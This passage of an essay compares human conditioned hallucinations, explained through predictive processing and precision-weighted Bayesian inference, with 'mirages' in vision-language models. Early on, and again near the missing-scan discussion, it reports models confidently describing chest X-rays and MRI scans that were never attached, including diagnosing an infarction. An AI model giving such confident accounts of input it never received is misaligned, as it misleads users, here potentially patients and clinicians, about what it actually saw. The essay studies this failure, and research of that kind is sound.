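# When priors outweigh weak evidence: hallucination in human perception and in multimodal AI models

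## Perception as inference, and how a multimodal model takes in an image

People sometimes perceive things that are not there, and AI models that accept images sometimes describe images they were never given. Predictive processing, a well-developed neuroscientific theory of human hallucination, holds that the brain combines its expectations with sensory input and hallucinates when it gives its expectations too much weight. The models' behaviour looks similar enough that the same theory might explain it.

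In *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026) showed 447 online volunteers pictures of either spiders or flowers while playing white noise, and on many trials they hid a faint tone in the noise. Volunteers reported whether they had heard a tone and held the key down to show how sure they were. The researchers left the tone out more often as the session went on, but volunteers still reported it on some trials with only noise. Psychologists call such a report a conditioned hallucination, because the earlier pairing of picture and tone produces it. People can have these hallucinations without being ill. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes a version with a checkerboard instead of spiders, in which all participants confidently reported some tones that had not been played, though people with a clinical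 history of hallucinations did so much more often.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked commercial AI models questions about images without attaching any. In one question, they asked what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. In another, they asked for signs of an acute infarction (tissue dying for lack of blood) on an MRI scan. Google's Gemini-3-Pro responded to the MRI question by describing a large bright area in the left half of the brain, naming the artery that supplies it, and concluding, with no hint of doubt, that the scan showed an infarction. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a chest X-ray that was also missing, and found the lungs clear.

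### Prior, evidence and posterior

Suppose a woman is waiting for a parcel and thinks there is a one in three chance that the courier is at the door. This is her prior, the belief she holds before taking the present input into account. Then she hears a muffled thud from the hall. Say that such a thud is four times as likely if the courier has just knocked as if nobody is there. That ratio is the evidence in the sound, meaning how strongly it favours one answer over the other. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 2 by four gives 4 to 2, so she should now think it two-thirds likely that the courier has come. This updated belief is called the posterior, and it is calculated using Bayes' rule. A neighbour who expects nobody, and starts at one in a hundred, should end up at about 4% after hearing the same thud.

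Now suppose she switches on the vacuum cleaner. The roar is the same whether or not anyone knocks, so the ratio is one and her posterior equals her prior, one in three. It is reasonable for her to fall back on the prior, since she has nothing better to go on, but she would be wrong to walk to the door certain that she had heard a knock, or to tell someone else that she had.

A volunteer who guesses "tone" through white noise may be guessing well, given how often a tone came with that picture, and so may a model that guesses what a scan of this kind usually shows. In both cases, the confidence and the failure to mention that the evidence was missing still need explaining.

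### Prediction down, error up

Predictive processing is the claim that the brain constantly and unconsciously does something like the parcel calculation. *Neural markers of predictive coding under perceptual uncertainty* describes the process as a cycle. Past experience supplies a hypothesis about what is out there. Higher levels of the cortex use it to predict the incoming signal and send the prediction to lower levels, which compare it with the signal that arrives. The part of the signal that the prediction doesn't account for, called the prediction error, travels back up and forces a revision of the hypothesis. The cycle repeats until little error remains. The brain weights each error by its precision, the reliability assigned to it (formally, one divided by its variance), so an error from a noisy signal changes the hypothesis less than an error from a clear one.

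On this account, after many pairings in the tone experiment, the sight of a spider brings up the hypothesis "tone", and the auditory system receives a matching prediction. White noise is weak evidence for or against a tone. It produces some prediction error, but the error has too little precision to displace the hypothesis. On most versions of the theory, the hypothesis that remains is what the person perceives, so the volunteer hears a tone. Ordinary hearing works the same way, except that the signal is usually good enough to correct a wrong hypothesis. This is why normal perception is informally described as a "controlled hallucination", a phrase that *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations* repeats.

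Predictive processing is one of several accounts of hallucination. Dolcini's *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* also discusses models that start from spontaneous activity in the early sensory areas, and others in which people mistake their own inner speech for an external voice. Predictive processing can incorporate much of both, but Dolcini concludes that no single fault in prediction explains every kind of hallucination. That seems right, since the patterns of light that come with migraine have little in common with the voices that come with schizophrenia.

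Ibn al-Haytham wrote in the 11th century that people perceive many visible properties by judgment and inference, but modern theorists usually credit the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, a 19th-century German scientist. Helmholtz thought the signals in the retinal nerves could differ only in hue, intensity and position, yet people see solid objects at a distance, and the objects seem to keep their size and colour as the viewer moves. As *Predictions not commands* recounts, he concluded that the brain must unconsciously infer the causes of its signals, and that people see whatever objects would have to be present to produce the image on the retina. *Helmholtz at 200* records his admission that little of this was new, though he had gathered the arguments over a wider range of phenomena than anyone before him.

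Swanson (2016), in *The Predictive Processing Paradigm Has Roots in Kant*, traces this view of perception back to Immanuel Kant and forward into computer science. Helmholtz called himself a faithful disciple of Kant, and an influential early paper on machine perception by Peter Dayan and colleagues, "The Helmholtz Machine," treated human perception as a statistical engine for inferring the probable causes of sensory input. Brain theory and machine learning have therefore borrowed from each other for decades, and some shared vocabulary is to be expected. However, the models that answer questions about X-rays are designed differently.

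### How a vision-language model takes in an image

A vision-language model turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers) and feeds them, together with some text, to a language model, which generates more text. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) built one from GLM-5.2, a language model that cannot process images. They left GLM-5.2 unchanged, so the parts of the combined model are unusually easy to tell apart.

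An image encoder, which they took from another model, represents the picture as a grid of small patches and produces a vector for each. It has about 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A projector with 50 million parameters then converts every patch vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, with 743 billion parameters, receives the converted patches and the question as one sequence and handles the patches exactly as if they were pieces of text. In symbols, the probability of an answer *a*, given an image *x* and a question *q*, is

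$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

where *E* is the encoder, *P* the projector, *f* the language model and emb(*q*) the question in the language model's own vector format. The semicolon joins the two sequences. If the image is missing, the sequence consists of the question alone. Nothing in the formula breaks, because a passage of plain text is exactly the kind of input that *f* processed throughout its original training.

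The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and training adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Lee and colleagues applied this penalty to the answers in 131,072 conversations about images, changing only the projector. The penalty is the same whether the probability came from the image patches or from the wording of the question. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on maths problems that the model received only as pictures, so the wording of the prompt gave no clues to the answers.

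Most developers train the projector alone at first, then train the projector and the language model together on dialogues about images, as *Seeing Beyond Words* (2025) and *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) both describe. Even so, text dominates the training. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Han, Tong and colleagues trained language models on up to a trillion tokens of text, then adapted them to images with one million captioned pictures and 3.5 million further examples, about 1.5 million of which contained no picture.

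Han and colleagues found that so little visual material suffices because text alone already teaches a model a great deal about the visible world. Language models that have never processed an image can write code that draws a three-dimensional scene. Han and colleagues call this knowledge "visual priors" and say explicitly that they do not mean priors in the Bayesian sense. The two are still connected, because when a vision-language model is given a question without the image, its stored knowledge yields a distribution over possible answers, called the question-only prior.

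Lee and colleagues measured how good such a prior can be, and they call the language model "the prior" when it answers without the image. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with pictures from many academic subjects, random guessing scores 12.2%. Their model scored 42.3% without the pictures and 56.8% with them, so about two-thirds of its margin over guessing needed no picture. The share depends heavily on how much information the question itself contains. In accounting, on the related MMMU benchmark, the pictures raised the score from 36.7% to 56.7%, because the figures appeared only in the pictures. In art, where general knowledge often suffices, the pictures did not raise the score. On six single-picture tasks from BLINK, a test of basic visual judgments such as which of two points is nearer, the model scored 41.7% without pictures, no better than chance.

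The image side still matters. Lee and colleagues found that the projector's output already distinguished an object from its background almost as well as any of the language model's 78 layers did. Roughly, the image side supplies what is in the picture and the text side adds what usually goes with it, so without a picture the model has only what usually goes with the question.

### What "hallucination" refers to

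Comparisons between people and machines easily go wrong because the word "hallucination" covers several different things. For a clinician, a hallucination is an experience that resembles perception but corresponds to nothing in the surroundings. In an illusion, the person misperceives a real object. Some cases, such as seeing a face in the folds of a curtain, fall somewhere between the two. Dolcini stresses that many patients keep what clinicians call insight, meaning that they know the thing they see is not there. A hallucination need not, then, involve a false belief.

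In AI, "hallucination" mostly means a false or unsupported statement. A vision-language model typically hallucinates by inventing details about a real image, such as a dog on an empty beach. By clinical standards, this is closer to an illusion, because the model misinterprets an input that is really there.

Asadi and colleagues introduced the term "mirage" for a model's description of visual input it never received, or an answer about that input, given with no sign of doubt. They distinguish it from hallucination because a model that invents a detail is still working on a task whose premises hold, while a mirage rests on the false premise that the model received an image. The distinction is useful partly because a mirage can be correct. If most questions of a certain form have the answer "yes", a model can answer "yes" about an absent X-ray and be right, but the answer is still a mirage.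 *Mirage Probes* (2026) extends the idea to answers given with the image present, by comparing them with the model's answers to the same questions without it. The resulting label is only a proxy, since nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the picture.

Of these machine errors, the mirage is the closest to what happened to Martin's volunteers, because in both cases the thing reported was absent. But a mirage is a piece of text, whatever we call it, and the clinical definition of hallucination requires an experience. Although the volunteers only pressed keys, Martin and colleagues cite brain imaging in which hallucinated tones engaged regions that respond to real ones, which suggests that people in these experiments do hear something.

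### Two published comparisons

Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, argues that hallucination is inherent in any system that predicts from incomplete data. The brain fills gaps in its input from prior expectations, a language model fills gaps in its knowledge with probable words, and both can be confident and wrong. Barros reviewed 75 articles, 35 on people and 40 on AI, and sorted the errors into sensory, confabulatory, factual and contextual types. Barros also acknowledges differences between the two. People can turn on a light or ask someone else, while a language model needs added machinery, such as a search tool, to check itself. The paper reports no experiment, and Barros intends the classification to provide "conceptual clarity—not perfect equivalence". The classification is least developed for sensory hallucination, where vision-language models would belong. Barros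 calls this category not directly applicable to text-only models and gives the example of an image generator, DeepDream, which adds dog-like features to arbitrary pictures.

Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, mainly considers whether people might mistake a model's false outputs for signs of consciousness. In a short passage, Šekrst borrows the neuroscientist Anil Seth's account of perception as controlled hallucination and suggests that a model, too, builds an internal picture that serves its purposes without giving access to objective truth. Šekrst limits this comparison considerably in a footnote, writing that human hallucinations are closely tied to perception and thought, whereas those of AI so far correspond to no mental state and arise from probabilistic mechanisms. Šekrst also reports some informal tests, such as asking older GPT models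 about the last survivor of the Titanic at different randomness settings, but these do not show how a system weighs expectation against input.

So the likeness in both papers is conceptual. The description "fills gaps with its best guess" fits brains and language models, but it would also fit almost any system that produces an answer from partial information, including a doctor's rule of thumb. Barros proposes the obvious next step of giving people and models similarly ambiguous material and comparing their errors.

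Such comparisons matter because it is still open whether brains and models share a mechanism or only a behaviour. If they share a mechanism, a model should rely more on its prior as an image gets worse, and something inside it should track how reliable the image is, as precision does in the theory of the brain. If they share only a behaviour, a missing image is just a shorter input, which the language model completes like any other text, without weighing evidence against a prior. In either case, a user who sent no scan could receive the same confident paragraph describing a stroke on it.

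## How precision divides influence between prior and evidence

The courier was either at the door or not, but precision is easier to follow when the answer is a position on a line, because a belief about a position has both a best guess and a spread around it. Suppose a woman reaches for a light switch in a hallway. From habit she expects it at position 0, give or take about one unit, so her prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then she glimpses the switch, and it appears to be at 10. How far she should move her hand toward 10 depends on how precise the glimpse was.

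### The weighted average

If her prior and the error in her glimpse both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, Bayes' rule reduces to two short formulas. Write μ₀ for the prior mean, *x* for the signal, and π₀ and πₛ for their precisions (one divided by the variance). Then

$$\mu_{\text{post}} = \frac{\pi_0\,\mu_0 + \pi_s\,x}{\pi_0 + \pi_s}, \qquad \pi_{\text{post}} = \pi_0 + \pi_s$$

The new best guess is an average of the prior mean and the signal, each weighted by its precision. The precision of the new belief is the sum of the prior's precision and the signal's precision.

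In good light the glimpse might have a variance of 1, which makes it as reliable as her habit. She should then reach for 5, halfway between the two, and her variance falls to 0.5. In poor light, with a sensory variance of 9, the glimpse has only a ninth of the prior's precision, so her best guess is 1 and her variance falls only to 0.9. In complete darkness there is no glimpse, so πₛ is zero and the formulas give the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1.

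An ideal observer, who applies Bayes' rule with the correct precisions, therefore returns to the prior when there is no evidence and keeps all of the prior's uncertainty. In the dark, a person's hand goes to 0 whether she is properly unsure where the switch is or as certain as if she had seen it there. So a researcher who records only where people reach cannot distinguish a sensible fallback from a false perception.

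Haarsma, Kok and Browning (2022), in *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis*, give the example of a person in a rainstorm who believes that someone is out looking for them. The rain blurs the view, so the belief counts for more, and the person is more likely to see a figure. They note that an unusually precise belief could have the same effect without any loss of sensory precision.

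### Four errors with the same numbers

So far the woman has known how reliable her habit and her eyes are. If she misjudges either reliability, the same formulas will give her a wrong answer, a wrong level of confidence, or both.

She might hold her prior too precisely, for example by treating her habit's variance as one-ninth when it is really 1. In good light she then reaches for 1 when she should reach for 5, and she believes her variance is 0.1. If she did this in many hallways, her squared errors would average 0.82, about eight times the variance she believes she has. She is also overconfident in the dark, where she assigns her guess a variance of 0.11 without having seen anything.

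If the light is good but she treats the glimpse as noise, giving it a variance of 9, she again reaches for 1 but is less sure, with a variance of 0.9. She is slightly underconfident, since her squared errors again average 0.82. In the dark, giving the glimpse this variance is no mistake. Distrusting one's senses can therefore explain why someone relies too heavily on a prior, but in this example it cannot explain why they are sure.

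In poor light, she might mistake noise for good evidence and assign a variance of 1 to a glimpse whose true variance is 9. She would then reach for 5 and think her variance is 0.5. Her squared errors would actually average 2.5, compared with 1 if she ignored her eyes altogether. Because she trusts the glimpse too much, her perception follows the noise more than her habit.

Finally, she might count something she generated herself as an observation. Standing in the dark, she pictures the switch at 0 and mistakes the picture for a glimpse with a variance of 1. Her best guess does not move, because the picture came from her prior, but her variance halves to 0.5 even though she has seen nothing. After nine such pictures it would be 0.1. One account of hearing voices involves this kind of mistake. Haarsma and colleagues describe an internal signal to the auditory cortex that normally marks speech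 as coming from the person's own mind. If the signal fails, the person may mistake inner speech for an outside voice. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* describes this as assigning too much precision to the neural signals that encode inner speech, and contrasts it with the view that the priors themselves are too precise.

To separate these errors, a researcher would first measure how reliable the glimpses are, then vary the light and ask for a confidence rating with each reach. The table gives the observer's best guess, followed by the variance the observer assigns to it. Any glimpse puts the switch at 10.

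| Observer | Good light (true variance 1) | Poor light (true variance 9) | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5, 0.5 | 1, 0.9 | 0, 1 |
| Holds the prior too precisely | 1, 0.1 | 0.12, 0.11 | 0, 0.11 |
| Treats every glimpse as poor | 1, 0.9 | 1, 0.9 | 0, 1 |
| Treats every glimpse as good | 5, 0.5 | 5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Counts an imagined glimpse at 0 | 3.3, 0.33 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0, 0.5 |

In good light, the woman would make the same best guess whether her prior was too precise or she trusted her eyesight too little, and only her confidence rating would distinguish the two errors. Trusting her eyesight too much would become apparent in poor light, especially over repeated trials with the switch in the same place. Her guesses in those trials would have a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with 0.3 for an ideal observer.

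Testing in darkness reveals both the over-precise prior and the imagined glimpse, because each leaves the observer too sure. But counting one imagined glimpse at the prior mean is mathematically the same as starting with a prior whose variance is 0.5, so no set of final guesses and ratings can separate them. To tell them apart, the researcher has to intervene in the process. One way is to ask for a confidence rating before the woman has had time to imagine anything, since an over-precise prior already makes her too confident at that point. Another is to have her picture the switch somewhere unexpected, say at 4. If she counts the picture as a glimpse, her guess moves to 2, whereas an over-precise prior on its own leaves it at 0.

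Martin and colleagues played white noise throughout their spider and flower experiment, so a report of hearing a tone when none was played could have come from any of the four errors or from a reasonable guess.

### Yes-or-no questions, and signals that fail to arrive

For a question such as "was there a tone?", the equivalent of the Gaussian rule is a sum of log-odds, the logarithms of the ratios between the two answers' probabilities:

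$$\log\frac{P(\text{present}\mid x)}{P(\text{absent}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} + \log\frac{P(x\mid \text{present})}{P(x\mid \text{absent})}$$

Zero means "present" and "absent" are equally likely, positive numbers favour "present" and negative numbers favour "absent". For the woman waiting for her parcel, the prior odds of 1 to 2 become −0.69 in natural logarithms. The thud adds 1.39 to give 0.69, and the roar of the vacuum cleaner adds zero. Precision affects the last term, because noisier evidence generally has a likelihood ratio closer to one and so changes the total less.

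*Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (Buck, Iigaya and Horga, 2025) applies this formula to a person in a noisy subway station who may have heard their name. It adds a term for how desirable it is to conclude that someone called, and the person says "yes" if the total is zero or more. A person who puts the probability of a call at 40% can still say "yes" if that answer is rewarding enough. This is why Buck and colleagues concentrate on false alarms made with high confidence, which they consider the closest laboratory counterpart of a hallucination.

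They also simulated which changes to the system would make people both readier to say "yes" and more confident in their false alarms, since both tendencies accompany hallucinations. Adding sensory noise raised the confidence but did not bias people towards "yes". They represented a strong prior as slow learning, meaning that new evidence barely shifts an expectation. Slow learning alone had neither effect, but it had both when the simulated people also started out expecting a signal. That makes sense, because a person who firmly believes that the chances of a signal are fifty-fifty has no reason to lean towards "yes".

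The absence of an expected signal is evidence to the extent that the observer would have noticed the signal. The woman in the hallway learns nothing about the switch from the darkness, but a listener can learn something from silence. Suppose a listener is 90% sure that a friend is talking in the next room. She would hear a voice 90% of the time if the friend were talking, and would think she heard one 10% of the time if not. If she hears nothing, her belief should fall to 50%, because silence is nine times as likely if the friend is quiet. With earplugs in, she would hear nothing in either case, so her belief should stay at 90%.

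Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations*, simulated a listener that can go wrong at this step. When they lowered the precision it assigned to sound, it treated sound and silence as about equally likely whether or not anyone was speaking. Silence then no longer lowered its confidence in an expected voice, so it could infer one in a silent room. The listener was like a person who has good hearing but reasons as if she were wearing earplugs. The researchers also describe an earlier simulation of birdsong, in which leaving out an expected part of the song led to a false perception once sensory precision was low enough.

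There is some evidence that brains register missing signals. Haarsma and colleagues cite reports that neural responses increase when a predicted stimulus fails to appear, as they should if the brain treats the omission as a prediction error.

The same reasoning applies when a user forgets to attach a scan. The scan's absence gives the model no evidence about whether the patient has had a stroke, so the model should keep the prior about a stroke that it formed from the question alone. But the absence is close to conclusive evidence that the model has not received a scan, which is what the model gets wrong in a mirage.

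### Precision as gain on prediction errors

The weighted average can also be written as a correction to a prediction:

$$\mu_{\text{post}} = \mu_0 + K\,(x - \mu_0), \qquad K = \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_0 + \pi_s}$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and *K* is the gain, the fraction of the error that the observer uses to update the guess. In the hallway the error is 10. The gain is 0.5 in good light and 0.1 in poor light, which gives the same guesses of 5 and 1 as before. In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) liken precision to a volume control on prediction errors and relate it to the Kalman gain, which engineers use to update an estimate from a series of imperfect measurements.

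A brain could reach this estimate without calculating *K* directly. It could start with a provisional estimate and adjust it using two errors, one moving it towards the signal and the other towards the prior, with each error multiplied by its own precision. The estimate stops moving when the two products are equal. In poor light this happens at 1, where the sensory error of 9 times a precision of one-ninth equals the prior error of 1 times a precision of 1. Friston and Parr place this multiplication in the superficial pyramidal cells, neurons in the upper layers of the cortex that, on their account, send prediction errors to higher areas. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* likewise describes precision as controlling how strongly these cells respond to their inputs.

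In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's influential 1999 model of the visual cortex, sensory precision reflected only the noise in the signal. In *Is Predictive Coding Falsifiable?*, Bowman, Collins and colleagues (2023) contrast this with newer versions of predictive coding, in which higher levels of the brain can raise or lower precision. The newer versions can explain much more because the precision the brain assigns to a signal can differ from the signal's actual precision.

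Feldman and Friston (2010), in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, used this freedom to explain attention. On their account, attending to a place means inferring that signals from it will be precise, which raises the gain on prediction errors from there. Their simulation of the Posner task, in which a cue indicates where a target is likely to appear, reproduced several known effects, including a bias towards the cued side and a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Bowman and colleagues apply the idea to an experiment in which people count the passes between basketball players in white and fail to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. The gorilla should cause a large prediction error, but the error has almost no effect if the task has lowered the gain on black objects enough.

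A simulation can only show that the mechanism would produce such effects. *The functional anatomy of attention* (Brown and Friston, 2013) provides evidence from brains by comparing models of magnetoencephalography recordings, which pick up the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Brown and Friston found it almost certain that differences in the gain of superficial pyramidal cells contributed to the recorded responses. The result supports the idea that gain control occurs in roughly the cells the theory predicts, though such a comparison can only rank the models the researchers included.

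### Weighing sight against touch

The standard evidence that people weight information by its reliability comes from a simpler experiment. Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four people to judge the height of a simulated raised bar, about 55 millimetres tall, by sight, touch or both. Participants saw the bar as a three-dimensional pattern of dots reflected in a mirror, and two motorised devices pushed back against their thumb and index finger as if they were gripping it. Ernst and Banks made the bar harder to judge by sight by shifting the dots randomly in depth, using four levels of this noise.

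They first measured each sense alone. People could reliably tell two bars apart by touch when the heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight, they needed a difference of only 4% without noise, but 20% at the highest noise level. The variance of a sense is proportional to the square of its threshold, so these thresholds determine how much weight vision should get when both senses are available. Using the rounded thresholds, that weight is about 0.82 without noise and 0.15 at the highest noise level.

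Then people saw and felt the bar at the same time. In some presentations, Ernst and Banks made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres. They inferred the weight given to each sense by finding which bar with matching seen and felt heights seemed equally tall. As the visual noise increased, people's judgments moved from the seen height towards the felt height, and the weights were close to those predicted. People also discriminated heights about as finely as they should if the precisions of the two senses add up. None of the four participants noticed that sight and touch had disagreed. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so they must have reset the weights within the one second each bar was present.

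Helbig and Ernst (2007) extended the test from size to shape in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that earlier findings of nearly optimal combination came from objects that people saw and felt in the same place.

The experiment supports the weighting rule more than predictive processing. It combined two sensory signals, sight and touch, and the calculation assumed that people had no prior preference for any height, so the experiment did not test how a prior competes with evidence. The result also does not require prediction errors. Ernst and Banks suggest that one group of neurons could respond to the seen height and another to the felt height, with each neuron preferring a particular height. Multiplying the two patterns of activity would give the correctly weighted estimate without the brain calculating a variance,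 because a noisy signal produces a broad, flat pattern that has little influence on where the product peaks.

They also kept the disagreements small, never more than 11%. They expect that people might discount one of the senses when the disagreement is larger. The Gaussian rule doesn't allow for this. In good light, it gives the woman in the hallway an estimate with a variance of 0.5 whether her glimpse puts the switch at 0 or at 10, although a switch ten standard deviations from its usual place should make her doubt her habit or her eyesight.

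### Can precision explain any result?

Ernst and Banks measured the reliability of each sense before making predictions. Researchers who study hallucinations often observe the behaviour first and then infer which precision must have been abnormal. Haarsma and colleagues object that this leaves the theory with too few constraints. If someone relies heavily on expectations, the prior may be too precise or the sensory evidence not precise enough. Relying on expectations too little may result from the opposite change in either. Theorists of psychosis have proposed all four changes, and each could occur at many levels of the brain.

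Friston and Parr mention a group of proofs, the complete class theorems, that make the worry more serious. Many theorists take them to imply that any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. Friston and Parr regard this as useful, since a clinician can ask which beliefs would make a patient's behaviour reasonable. But if every possible behaviour fits some set of priors, finding a set that fits a particular patient's behaviour is no evidence that the patient's brain uses it.

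*Active inference and oculomotor pursuit* reports an experiment in which volunteers followed a moving target with their eyes. In some conditions, the target's motion was noisy. The researchers expected the noise to lower the precision of the volunteers' priors and of their beliefs about motion, but not to change sensory precision. In the fitted model, two of the precisions changed by a factor of roughly 60, far more than anything else. But the volunteers seemed to be attending more closely to sensory and motion information, and the precision of their priors had not changed. The theory can easily explain either this result or the expected one, so we know that the prediction partly failed only because the researchers had said in advance which precisions should change.

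Bowman and colleagues reply that precision has side effects researchers can check. Basic predictive coding implies that expected stimuli cause smaller brain responses than surprising ones. When an experiment finds the opposite, a defender of the theory can say that the brain gave the expected stimulus more precision. In Bowman and colleagues' simulations, extra precision did reverse the pattern, but because precision acts as gain, it also made the response faster and raised its frequency. If the response to an expected stimulus were larger but no earlier, that would therefore count against the explanation. They note that if the brain instead recruited more neurons, the response would grow without speeding up. They also suggest testing whether sensory noise and attention act on the same quantity, as the theory holds. If so, attention should help less as the signal gets cleaner, and eventually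 not at all.

Haarsma and colleagues want to measure sensory signals and feedback from higher brain areas separately. Sensory signals arrive mainly in the middle layers of a cortical area, while feedback arrives mostly in the other layers. Brain scanners with sub-millimetre resolution can now distinguish these layers, so researchers might be able to tell whether a patient's feedback is too strong or the sensory signal too weak.

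In *Predict this*, Samara (2026) criticises "elastic appeals to precision" made after the results are in. Samara asks researchers who use the vocabulary without a full mathematical model to state what the brain is predicting, how they will measure the error, how the brain reduces it, which precision they mean, and what result would favour a rival explanation. In an example about anxiety, Samara suggests that changing people's expectations should have the larger effect if over-precise priors are to blame, while changing the quality of bodily signals should have the larger effect if weak signals are to blame.

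The Gaussian rule does not guarantee that better evidence will distinguish an overly precise prior from underrated evidence, though expecting it to is a sensible starting point. The best guess depends only on the ratio of the prior's precision to the evidence's. Of the two observers who reached for 1 in good light, one had too precise a prior and the other underrated the precision of her eyesight by a factor of nine. If a brighter bulb made the glimpse nine times as precise, both would reach for 5, assuming the second still underrated her eyesight by the same factor. Only their confidence would differ, with a variance of about 0.06 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

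Buck and colleagues found a similar problem with standard hearing tasks. They simulated people with known settings and mostly failed to recover those settings from the simulated answers. In these tasks, the chance of a signal often stays constant and any rewards are usually for correct answers, so it is hard to separate expecting a signal from wanting to report one. They propose a task that varies the chance of a signal and the reward for saying "yes" independently, and in simulations they recovered the settings better with it.

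Critics are therefore right that many individual explanations are unfalsifiable, but the theory can still be tested. Researchers can test a claim about precision if they change the reliability of the evidence by a known amount and record confidence as well as answers. This is easier with a vision-language model than with a person, because a researcher can blur the same image in fixed steps, remove it, and read the probability of each answer directly.

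## Experiments in which people learn to hear absent tones

In the conditioned hallucinations task, researchers teach listeners to expect a tone, then make it fainter in known steps or leave it out. This lets them test claims about precision in people. The idea goes back at least to 1941, when the psychologist D. G. Ellson published experiments in which people reported tones that nobody had played.

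Early experiments gave mixed results. Fry, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations*, mention one study that paired tones with colours and found no effect, and another in which up to 95% of participants hallucinated at least once. Many early experimenters hypnotised their participants, which seems to strengthen the effect. Fry and colleagues also point out that the weaker results came from studies in which people passively watched the pairings, whereas the more successful studies had them judge the second stimulus during training.

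### From threshold to absent tone

The modern task requires a judgement on every trial. *Modeling perception and behavior in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis* (Kafadar, Mittal and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure, which starts by measuring how well each person can hear a 1 kHz tone in white noise. Over two interleaved runs of 40 trials, a computer program adjusts the tone's loudness based on the person's previous answers until it finds the level that the person detects 75% of the time. The researchers then fit a curve to the answers to estimate the levels that the person should detect 50% and 25% of the time. A "25% tone" is therefore about equally hard for everyone to detect, however good their hearing.

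The main part has 12 blocks of 30 trials. On each trial, a checkerboard flashes for one second. In the early blocks, a 75% tone usually comes with it, so participants learn to expect a tone when they see the checkerboard. Gradually, 75% tones become rarer, while fainter tones and trials with no tone become more common. As in the spider and flower experiment, participants answer "yes" or "no" and show their confidence by how long they hold the key.

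Some reports of absent tones could be sensible guesses. Suppose 70% of trials contain a faint tone, and a listener notices it on 25% of those trials and wrongly thinks she hears one on 10% of the others. When she notices nothing, there is still a 66% chance that a tone was there, so if she is trying to be right as often as possible, she would press "yes", though without much confidence.

### Voice-hearers with and without an illness

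Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, gave the task to four groups. Fifteen people had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a similar illness but did not hear voices, 15 heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and 15 had neither voices nor a diagnosis. Without the healthy voice-hearers, it would be hard to separate the effects of hearing voices from those of being ill. Berdik (2025) reports in *When People Hear Voices, But Only When They Want To* that Powers began looking for such people at a psychic fair in Connecticut, where he met a medium who worked as an emergency dispatcher and could start and stop her voices at will.

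All four groups reported some absent tones, but the voice-hearers reported far more, whether or not they were ill. Berdik gives rates of up to 35% for voice-hearers and 5% to 10% for the others. The voice-hearers were also more confident when they reported an absent tone, by 25 to 30% according to PBS's *Anyone Can Be Trained to Hallucinate, and That's Teaching Scientists About Perception*. The evidence for a difference was much stronger for rates (p = 0.00006) than for confidence (p = 0.045). Both measures rose with the severity of people's hallucinations outside the laboratory.

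The groups detected 75% tones about equally well. Voice-hearers said "yes" more often only when the tone was absent or at its faintest, which is when expectations should matter most.

### A model of the listener's beliefs

To work out what produced the extra reports, Powers and colleagues fitted the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter, a Bayesian model of someone learning in a changing world, to each person's answers. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues, 2014) is a standard source for the model. In this task it has three levels. The lowest is the belief that a tone is present on this trial, the middle one is the belief that the checkerboard goes with a tone, and the highest is the belief about how quickly that link is changing (its volatility).

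The middle belief, μ₂, is in log-odds. It sets the expectation for the next trial, and the outcome of the trial then corrects it:

$$\hat{\mu}_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_2}}, \qquad \Delta\mu_2 = \sigma_2\,(\mu_1 - \hat{\mu}_1)$$

Here μ̂₁ is the expected probability of a tone, μ₁ is the listener's belief after the trial, and σ₂ is her uncertainty about the link, expressed as a variance. She learns more from the same surprise when she is less sure of the link to begin with. Suppose μ₂ is 0.4, so she gives the next tone a 60% chance. If she is then certain that no tone came, the prediction error is −0.6. With σ₂ at 0.5, μ₂ falls to 0.1 and she gives the following tone a 52% chance. With σ₂ at 1, μ₂ falls to −0.2 and she gives it a 45% chance.

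The highest level, her belief about how quickly the link is changing (its volatility), controls this uncertainty. If she thinks the link is changing quickly, σ₂ grows and she learns faster. She corrects this belief too, because surprises larger than she expected suggest that the link is changing. *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (2026) describes this tracking of volatility as the filter's main difference from classic predictive coding, in which higher levels predict the values of lower ones but not how quickly those values change. Two numbers fitted to each person, called evolution rates, set how readily the middle and highest beliefs change.

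Powers and colleagues added a parameter, ν, for how heavily a person weighs expectation against sound. At ν = 1 the two count equally, and above 1 the expectation counts for more. A simple rule of this kind is

$$\mu_1 = \frac{\nu\,\hat{\mu}_1 + u}{\nu + 1}$$

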